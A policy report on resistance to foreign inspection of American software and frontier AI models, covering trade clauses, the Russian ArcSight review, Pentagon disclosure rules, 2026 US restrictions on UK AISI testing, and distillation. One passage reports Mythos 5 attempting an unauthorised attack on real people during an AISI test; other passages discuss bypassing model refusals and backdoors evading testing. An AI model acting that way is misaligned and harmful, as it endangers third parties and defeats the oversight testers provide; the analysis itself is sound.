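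Digital barriers were prominent again under the second Trump administration. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, listed restrictive data policies first in its summary of the barriers in the 2025 report. The 2026 report criticised China for forced technology transfer, according to New Kerala's *US Trade Report Brands China a "Systemic Rival," Highlights Tech Domination Plans* (2026). CCIA (2026) welcomed USTR's attention to digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, cloud restrictions and payments for news, but its list did not include source code. CCIA had no reason to omit one of its members' major complaints, so demands for code were probably not among USTR's main digital concerns that year.

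### The proposal to protect model weights

When the USMCA came up for review in 2026, CCIA asked for an annex on AI. In it, the three countries would promise not to make companies disclose model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. CCIA presented the annex as a way to promote exports of American AI and did not mention China or leaked secrets in that part of its submission. The request suggests that the industry is not confident that article 19.16 already protects weights.

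The proposal is narrower than its opponents have described. Rahimian Bajgiran argued that it would prevent Canada from adopting oversight like that of the European Union, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI, or the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release. But neither documentation nor testing necessarily requires handing over model weights. CCIA also asked the three governments to share their test results and recognise each other's assessments of AI systems, so it evidently expected some official examination to continue.

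Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky objected to the proposal in July 2026. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026), also asked USTR to remove the existing source code clause, warning that it made it harder for American authorities to regulate technology companies before harm occurred. As worded, however, the clause restricts American regulators only when a Canadian or Mexican owns the software. An American law requiring every developer to submit its code could break the agreement when applied to a Canadian company, but not when applied to OpenAI or Google.

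The clause has not changed so far. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its current form. The agreement stays in force until July 2036, with annual reviews, according to DLA Piper's *US declines to extend the USMCA* (2026). Rahimian Bajgiran treated the AI annex as an American negotiating proposal, but by mid-October ICPA had found no published government text on AI source code or model weights. Canada suspended its trade talks with the United States in August, and USTR is taking comments on the next review until 12 January 2027.

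### The Russian review of Pentagon software

The trade clauses treat a demand for source code mainly as an unfair condition of sale. In 2017 an American company agreed to such a demand, which gave the US military reason to worry.

In October 2017, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian defence agency examine the code of ArcSight, a security program that the Pentagon used (Schectman, Volz and Stubbs, *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon*, 2017). The report relied on Russian regulatory records and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the review, which are better evidence than an anonymous complaint about a meeting. A Russian company called Echelon carried out the review for the agency in 2016, while HPE was trying to sell the software in Russia (summarised in Engadget, *HP Enterprise let Russia review the Pentagon's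 security software*, 2017).

ArcSight alerted analysts in the US Army, Air Force and Navy to signs of a possible attack, such as many failed login attempts. An attacker who understood its code might find a way to disable its alerts or avoid triggering them. That could be more damaging than a flaw in an ordinary program, because analysts would keep trusting a system that no longer warned them. HPE replied that it "has never and will never take actions that compromise the security of our products", according to E-Commerce Times' *HPE Gave Russia Deep Dive Into Security Software Used by Pentagon*. None of these accounts connects the review to an actual attack.

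Russia's stated reason, much like China's after the Snowden disclosures, was to make sure the American program was safe before buying it for Russian systems. Rosenzweig (2017), in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, called this purpose "reasonable-sounding", at least nominally. An American agency would want the same assurance before it installed Russian software on a sensitive network. To the extent that Russia asked as a buyer, a clause like article 19.16 would not have prevented the review even if Russia had signed one, because government procurement is excluded.

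Two weeks after the report, Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote to Defense Secretary James Mattis about the safety of the Pentagon's networks. Shaheen (2017) described ArcSight as a significant part of the military's cyber defences and treated the review as a danger to them. She did not raise HPE's commercial interests.

### Section 1655

The following year, Congress barred the Department of Defense from using certain products unless the supplier discloses whether it has let a foreign government review the code. The rule, section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, covers information technology, cybersecurity, industrial control systems and weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024). The rule still lets companies show their code abroad and bid for contracts, but the department will know about any such review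 when it decides what to buy.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) asked the department to clarify which reviews counted. One part of the law concerned non-commercial products developed for the department. In a statement accompanying the law, the legislators who agreed its final text also referred to products the department was using or intended to use, if a government on a separate list of cybersecurity concerns had seen the source code. A rule limited to custom-made software would not have covered the ArcSight case, which had caused the alarm, because ArcSight was a commercial product that many private companies used.

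The legislators also pressed the department to exempt products whose makers had disclosed very little, and only under restricted conditions. This would help companies such as IBM, whose supervised viewings protect against copying much better than against an attack.

The department did not propose detailed rules until 15 November 2024, more than six years after Congress passed the law, as Crowell & Moring's *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule* (2024) noted. The draft went further than the law. It would cover reviews by any foreign person as well as by foreign governments, and companies would have to report an obligation to allow a review even if none had yet taken place, according to Inside Government Contracts (2024). It would apply to bidders and contractors wherever they were based, but would exempt open-source software.

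Under the trade clauses, a company that gives in to a foreign regulator's demand to review its code is a victim, and its government asks the other country to stop. Section 1655 instead treats the company as a possible danger to its own government, which wants to know what the company has revealed. It does not matter whether the company agreed freely or under pressure, or whether a competitor gained anything. Some countries had already applied the same reasoning to suppliers that disclosed encryption details to Chinese regulators.

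If HPE had refused the Russian review, it could have lost sales in Russia. Under section 1655, a supplier that agrees to such a review could lose sales to the Pentagon, which for most American companies is a far larger customer than Russia. The law therefore gives companies a commercial reason to refuse foreign inspection, even when they trust the inspectors.

An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon could face the same choice. The 2024 proposal covers information technology without singling out AI, so a developer that let a foreign regulator read the code behind its model would probably have to report it. If the regulator only sent test questions, the developer would have disclosed no code. As with article 19.16, it is less clear how the proposal would treat giving the regulator the model weights.

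## Resistance to foreign inspection of American AI models

A British government body tested American frontier models for more than two years before the White House publicly objected. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain set up in 2023, relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. According to AISI's published updates, by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to share access and test models together. By the end of the year the two had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

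The objection came in September 2026, after a summer in which the federal government took increasing control over who could use new American models.

### The export order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a preview version was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

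On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the federal government review certain frontier models for cybersecurity risks. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) explains that the government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer released it to other organisations. The review was voluntary, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause in the order that bars interpreting it as authorising compulsory licensing.

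Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. The administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and that someone would use them for cyberattacks. It believed users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for attackers. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen let Fable find only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It shut both models down for everyone because it saw no other way to comply.

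The order applied to allies too. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

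Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed on 26 June but said government control over access should not become the long-term norm. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

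### White House control over access from July

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could use the latest frontier models, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed government approval.

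A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense. A developer that formally decides for itself may still choose the partners the government prefers, having seen the Commerce Department stop Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI's public statement that it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request is better evidence of government influence than either anonymous account.

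In early August the administration finished a framework for these reviews but declined to publish it. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Companies can voluntarily submit these models for government review under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework also rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

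Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only. He argued that the export order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. His organisation opposes much of what Trump does, but the sequence of events supports his argument, since OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order.

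In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework contains such a limit, the White House's September request about Britain may only have applied terms that developers had already accepted; otherwise, the White House was asking for something new.

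The executive order's review period comes before a developer releases a model to "other organisations", which could include AISI. A developer that followed the order would therefore show a covered model to the US government first, but nothing in the order's reported terms would stop the developer from giving it to AISI afterwards. The order also seems to have had a narrower purpose. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said in June that the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not each new version of an existing model.

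### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had access. According to the newspaper, it was the first major model a developer had withheld from AISI before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

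Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The British government avoided criticising the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also began testing a Mythos model that month after long negotiations, but it received the older Mythos 5.

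A general rule against foreign testers does not explain this pattern well. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations. Either something had changed by September, or Mythos 5.1 was a special case.

One possible explanation is an earlier security incident, rather than Britain being foreign. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack on real people and organisations by tampering with software that others might use. A person rejected the code it submitted, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cybersecurity tests and tightened its monitoring. It may have been reluctant to put a newer model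 into a similar test so soon. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had made to its testing environment. But Anthropic never publicly gave the incident as its reason, and American organisations that had access to Mythos 5.1 could have made similar mistakes.

### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

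Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 that week, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) linked the request to these launches in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI can usually test a model that is on sale as any other customer would. Early access matters more because a developer can still strengthen the model's safeguards before release, and because a government may be able to test a version with fewer restrictions.

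A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US should review the models before other countries do "because they're American companies", which the official said had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

The official spoke anonymously, so no one in the administration had given either reason on the record. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

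The claim about nationality would justify an American first look at any model, even one that posed no security risk. The point about American systems is more specific. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a British tester who runs it may learn of flaws that American agencies have not yet repaired. Delaying British access gives those agencies time to repair them, but British agencies that use the same software also have to wait to look for them. The argument supports a delay for models that are much better at finding flaws than earlier ones. It is a weaker reason to delay every new release, and it would not explain keeping AISI out after the American review had finished.

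How consistent the policy had been is also unclear. Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If American officials had already reviewed Astra, the test fits a rule that the United States reviews models first. Otherwise, either the official's account of the policy was wrong or the White House had enforced it unevenly.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic had already said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company publicly objected to British testing or defended the government's reasons.

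In the British case, the documented objection came from the White House. The developers had cooperated with AISI for years before complying with their own government's request. They may have privately welcomed the request, since pre-release testing takes time and can produce embarrassing findings, but neither company has publicly complained about AISI on those grounds.

### The reported reversal in October

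On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would again let developers give AISI early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear from accounts of the reversal whether the United States still gets each model first. If it does, the reversal may only shorten Britain's wait. AISI's published updates up to 26 October include no pre-release test of a newer American model, though AISI does not publish every test at once.

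The quick reversal suggests that the administration did not regard British testing as a serious danger to American technology. It came less than three weeks after the request became public, and The Telegraph attributed it to lobbying rather than to new safeguards at AISI. If the administration had feared that Britain would leak the models, it would probably have wanted better protection before changing its position.

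Some researchers were more worried about what the United States would lose. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and wrote that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If so, pausing the British tests could mean that fewer people look for dangerous behaviour before a launch.

### China's access to American models

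American developers restrict ordinary use of their models from China, so the question of inspection rarely arises. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also warned that they could use distillation to develop competing models, training them on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

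Of the developer statements, this one comes closest to the older complaints about China. Like the critics of Chinese source code reviews, Anthropic feared that a company would have to give a security service what it knew. But the company it had in mind was a Chinese customer, whereas in forced technology transfer the government pressures the foreign company itself. Anthropic did not mention licences, expert panels or foreign inspectors.

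The restrictions also remove the usual source of that pressure. Chinese officials could influence car makers and cloud providers because these companies wanted to sell in China. A developer that does not offer its model there has no application for them to delay. China does require public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code.

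Western authorities can examine some Chinese models without asking Beijing because the weights are public. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They did not need special access from Moonshot to test it, and they found that it trailed the leading American models in cybersecurity tasks. Chinese authorities cannot examine those American models in the same way because the models are closed.

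### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump rejected international control of AI in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request about AISI became public. He said the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said regulation would stifle growth. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks.

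Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were going to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had rejected. Their support for oversight in principle makes it harder to describe the developers as opposed to all foreign involvement, but it does not commit either man to letting foreign officials, least of all Chinese ones, examine model weights.

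China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position commits China to little as long as nobody has agreed on what the overseers could inspect. A UN body could, for example, collect written reports about accidents without testing a model.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in New York later that September. Axios reported that the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). One government could use such a channel to warn the other that a model had escaped its developer's control, and to describe the danger without giving access to the model.

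The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

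None of these reported commitments would let either country examine the other's models. The reported remarks did not attribute this omission to China's record on technology transfer. If the guardrails ever become specific limits on what a model may do, each government will want a way to check the other's compliance, such as inspection.

### Which reasons people have given

American officials or developers could have at least six reasons to resist foreign inspection. They may fear that the inspectors will help a competitor copy the model, or that a security service will exploit what they learn. They may want their own government to inspect the model first, or to repair American systems before others learn of flaws. They may reject foreign regulation altogether, or want to avoid the cost and delay of another review.

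In the table below, "something like it" means the speaker feared that a foreign state or its companies would obtain American technology by some means other than Chinese forced transfer. "Neither" means the reported statement mentions neither of these.

| Statement | Who or what it was about | Reason | Link to Chinese forced transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales restrictions, September 2025 | Customers under Chinese control | Copying and exploitation by security services | Something like it |
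| Lutnick's letter, June 2026 | Foreign users of two models | Exploitation by security services | Something like it |
| Sacks on the shorter review period, June 2026 | Review by the US government | Delay | Neither |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limits requested by the US government | Objection to government control of access | Neither |
| US officials on distillation, summer 2026 | Chinese developers | Copying | Something like it |
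| Anthropic on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Access for foreign partners | None given beyond coordination with the US government | Neither |
| Trump's UN speech, September 2026 | International control of AI | Objection to foreign regulation | Neither |
| Unnamed official on American companies, September 2026 | Testing by AISI | Wanting the first look | Neither |
| Unnamed official on securing US systems, September 2026 | Testing by AISI | Protecting US systems | Neither |

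None of these statements cites forced technology transfer in China as a reason to resist foreign inspection of an AI model. The three that express a similar fear are about customers, users or competitors. The two that deal directly with a foreign inspector concern Britain, and neither mentions copying or espionage. These statements therefore provide no direct evidence that forced transfer in China caused the resistance.

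The American software industry cited forced technology transfer when it defended the North American ban on source code demands. But it was writing about regulators in Canada and Mexico, so its argument does not explain what the White House asked of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Officials may have had reasons they didn't mention. An administration would be unlikely to tell reporters that it distrusted Britain's ability to keep secrets, and people who spent years on trade disputes with China may have become suspicious of any foreign reviewer. The published statements contain no evidence of either motive, though private letters or minutes might.

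AISI shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. A suspicious official could have raised this connection, just as American critics had stressed the links between Chinese code reviewers and the Ministry of State Security. But Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, and nobody has accused AISI of using a developer's secrets against that developer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that even independent evaluators have moved closer to national security bodies, so testers with no such links may become harder to find.

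The fear of theft is well founded, but inspection is only one way to steal a model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Refusing inspection would avoid an added risk, whose size depends on what the inspector can see, but it would not fix that lack of security.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, offered a broader explanation for the decision on Mythos 5.1, arguing that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. In that light, a network of foreign institutes that depend on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This explanation fits Trump's speech, although AISI cannot stop a release and tests only what developers choose to provide. It also explains why the White House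 asked developers to make Britain, an ally, wait. China's history of forced technology transfer cannot easily explain that, because Britain had no comparable record of using licences to obtain American technology.

Developers and their supporters have cited delay more openly than any other reason for resisting review, but they were complaining about review by the American government. Sacks praised the cut in the American review period from 90 days to 30 because "every day counts" in the AI race. Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and promised to work towards general availability as fast as possible. A company that resents American review has an obvious reason to avoid a second review abroad, but it is a guess that companies see foreign review this way.

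### China's limits on outgoing AI technology

China also restricts foreign access to its AI technology. In April 2026 its investment screening body blocked the foreign purchase of an AI company of Chinese origin that had reorganised abroad. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes this as the body's first publicly disclosed prohibition, but does not name the companies. The description matches Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved its operations to Singapore before Meta bought it. The Nation Thailand reported that Beijing ordered Meta to reverse the purchase.

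The State Council followed with rules that took effect on 1 July. Companies need official approval before they export restricted technologies, services or related data, and the authorities can undo a foreign deal even after completion. A company in a sensitive industry also needs permission to send technical staff to work abroad, give technical advice across the border or arrange training that could amount to a technology transfer.

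Chinese joint ventures once acquired foreign know-how in much the same ways, through engineers, advice and training. China now has technology of its own to protect, and it treats these ordinary business contacts as possible leaks. The United States does the same with its export controls. Under China's rules, a Chinese developer might need Beijing's approval before sending engineers abroad to explain an unreleased model to a foreign regulator.

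## What an inspector could take from an AI model

How much a foreign inspector could take from an AI developer depends on what the developer shows, and most outside testers see very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they often can only send a model questions and read its answers, and that the developer decides whether they can do even that. Regulators usually have no more access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a regulator who arrives after an incident as a standard example of an investigator limited to questions and answers, who needs the developer's cooperation to learn anything more.

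### Test questions

A tester may send a model thousands of questions. The answers can show whether the model gives usable help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and how easily a user can get around its refusals. Some testers also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

This kind of testing can miss a lot because testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A model with a backdoor looks normal to a tester who never types the trigger.

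If an inspector only puts questions to the model, the weights, training code and documents stay with the developer. A competitor could still train its own model on the answers, and a security service could learn what a new model can do before the public does. If the developer also shows the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, a tester can work out some details of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Testers want these probabilities because they can then repeat each test fewer times, but the developer can withhold them.

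American law may treat even this access as a transfer of technology. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) explains that the export order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use two models that ran on Anthropic's own systems. While the order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence before a British official could query either model.

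### A model without its safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that block some questions and answers. Testers often want a version without these safeguards, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. Comparing that version with the protected one also shows how well the safeguards work.

A hostile security service would value the unprotected version more than the public one. It could use the model to prepare a real attack during the test, and the developer would have to spot it among many simulated ones. An inspector could also remember a prompt that gets past the filters and use it after release. A competitor would gain less, since it can make an unrestricted version of its own model by leaving out the safety training.

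### Internal documents and training methods

Reviewers who read a developer's documents can check its safety claims against its own test results and look for dangers it overlooked. They can also interpret test results better. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. The drawing looks less impressive to someone who knows that the training data may have contained many similar drawings of animals.

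Training methods are the closest equivalent to the exact temperatures and pressures that a Chinese agency once demanded from a manufacturer. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing power as one with current methods. A single idea can be valuable. FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the main calculations in a language model, made that calculation up to 7.6 times as fast, according to its inventors. They published it, but a company that found something similar today might keep it secret.

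A reader can remember an idea like this and explain it to a competitor in a few minutes. The competitor needs chips and engineers to use it, and leading Chinese developers have both. A lack of expertise limited what many local firms learned from foreign investors, but it would do little to limit what these developers could learn.

A reviewer does not always need the most sensitive version of a document. A list of excluded topics may be enough to begin checking whether a developer removed dangerous biology from its training data. A full account of how the developer selected and filtered the data would allow a better check, but would also show a competitor how to copy the process. The chemical manufacturer had the same disagreement with its reviewers over whether to provide ranges or exact values.

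### Tests on weights that stay with the developer

A developer can let an inspector test a model's weights without giving the inspector a copy. The inspector sends a program to the developer's computers, which run it and return the result. The program could record which parts of the model are active when the model gives a false answer, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability reappears. These tests can reveal behaviour that questioning the model did not.

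The measurements could also help an inspector reconstruct parts of the model, including, in principle, some of its weights. The developer can reduce this risk by checking each program and limiting what it returns.

Supervised access protects a model's weights better than it protected the source code that Chinese officials read in secure rooms. An inspector can remember a flaw in code but cannot memorise a useful part of the weights, which are a very long list of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The inspector could still remember what the tests found, including any way to defeat the model's safeguards.

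### A copy of the weights

Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each taking up one byte. The weights would fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes.

A competitor that steals the settings of a chemical process still has to buy the equipment, hire people who can run it and probably spend months correcting mistakes. A copied AI model works as well as the original as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers. In this example, a dozen processors with 100 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model, and many companies and any large intelligence service could afford them. Serving millions of customers would take far more processors. Whoever has the copy can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or see how anyone uses it.

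A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model but not the developer's method for making it or the ability to build the next one. The copy therefore loses commercial value as better models appear. This decline matters less to a security service, which may need only a few weeks' use of a model that finds software flaws.

A copy of the model would let an inspector run tests without revealing them to the developer, and be sure the developer had not substituted another model. But most safety tests can run on the developer's own computers, so a demand for a copy is the hardest of these requests to justify.

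### What customers can already take

Distillation requires only the access that a customer has. Developers put questions to a strong model, select the good answers and train another model to give similar ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

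Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne republished the Reuters report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation can pass on selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. It is common in other countries and is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

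On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said the companies had shared subscriptions and used grey-market resellers to get around regional bans, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory disputed the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls this the sharpest line in the document, because the figure had convinced markets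 that a frontier model could be built very cheaply.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating that year, but then the period they gave would be wrong.

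The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only three days in June 2026 before shutting it down for the rest of the month, and AISI published its tests of Kimi K3 in July. If they are right, a competitor can take useful skills from a new model within weeks.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied the next day, urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, but said she had not read the reports, so her answer did not address the specific claims (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). According to a US official, Chinese officials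 at talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A few billion tokens is a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model, but a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary text. Training the same model with and without the distilled answers would be a fair test of their effect. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

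For a competitor, ordinary customer access can be more useful than a supervised safety test. A competitor with many customer accounts can ask about law, programming and anything else its own model does badly, while an inspector works under a known name and asks mostly about dangers. But a safety test can easily produce a few thousand answers, which were enough for the Shanghai project. Inspectors might also see the full chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers and distillers try to extract. The agencies advised developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but doing this to an inspector would spoil the test.

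### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain has also inspected a foreign company's source code. In November 2010, under an agreement between the government and the Chinese company Huawei, a centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for flaws in equipment that Huawei sold to British telecommunications networks.

Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned the staff's independence and recommended that they work for the intelligence agency GCHQ instead. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected this recommendation in a review for the prime minister, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He concluded that Huawei employees could get complete access to the company's code and engineers, whereas its confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would hinder outsiders. But GCHQ would lead the selection of senior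 staff.

The reviewers also needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. There were 38 reviewers at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). British officials checked the security of the building, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved the building to hold all the company's source code.

The Oversight Board had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from the government and British telecommunications companies. Every year Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

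Darroch had found that the flaws discovered by 2013 could be genuine design weaknesses or coding errors. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. It could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) pointed out that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board wrote that its findings were about "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene", as quoted in the South China Morning Post.

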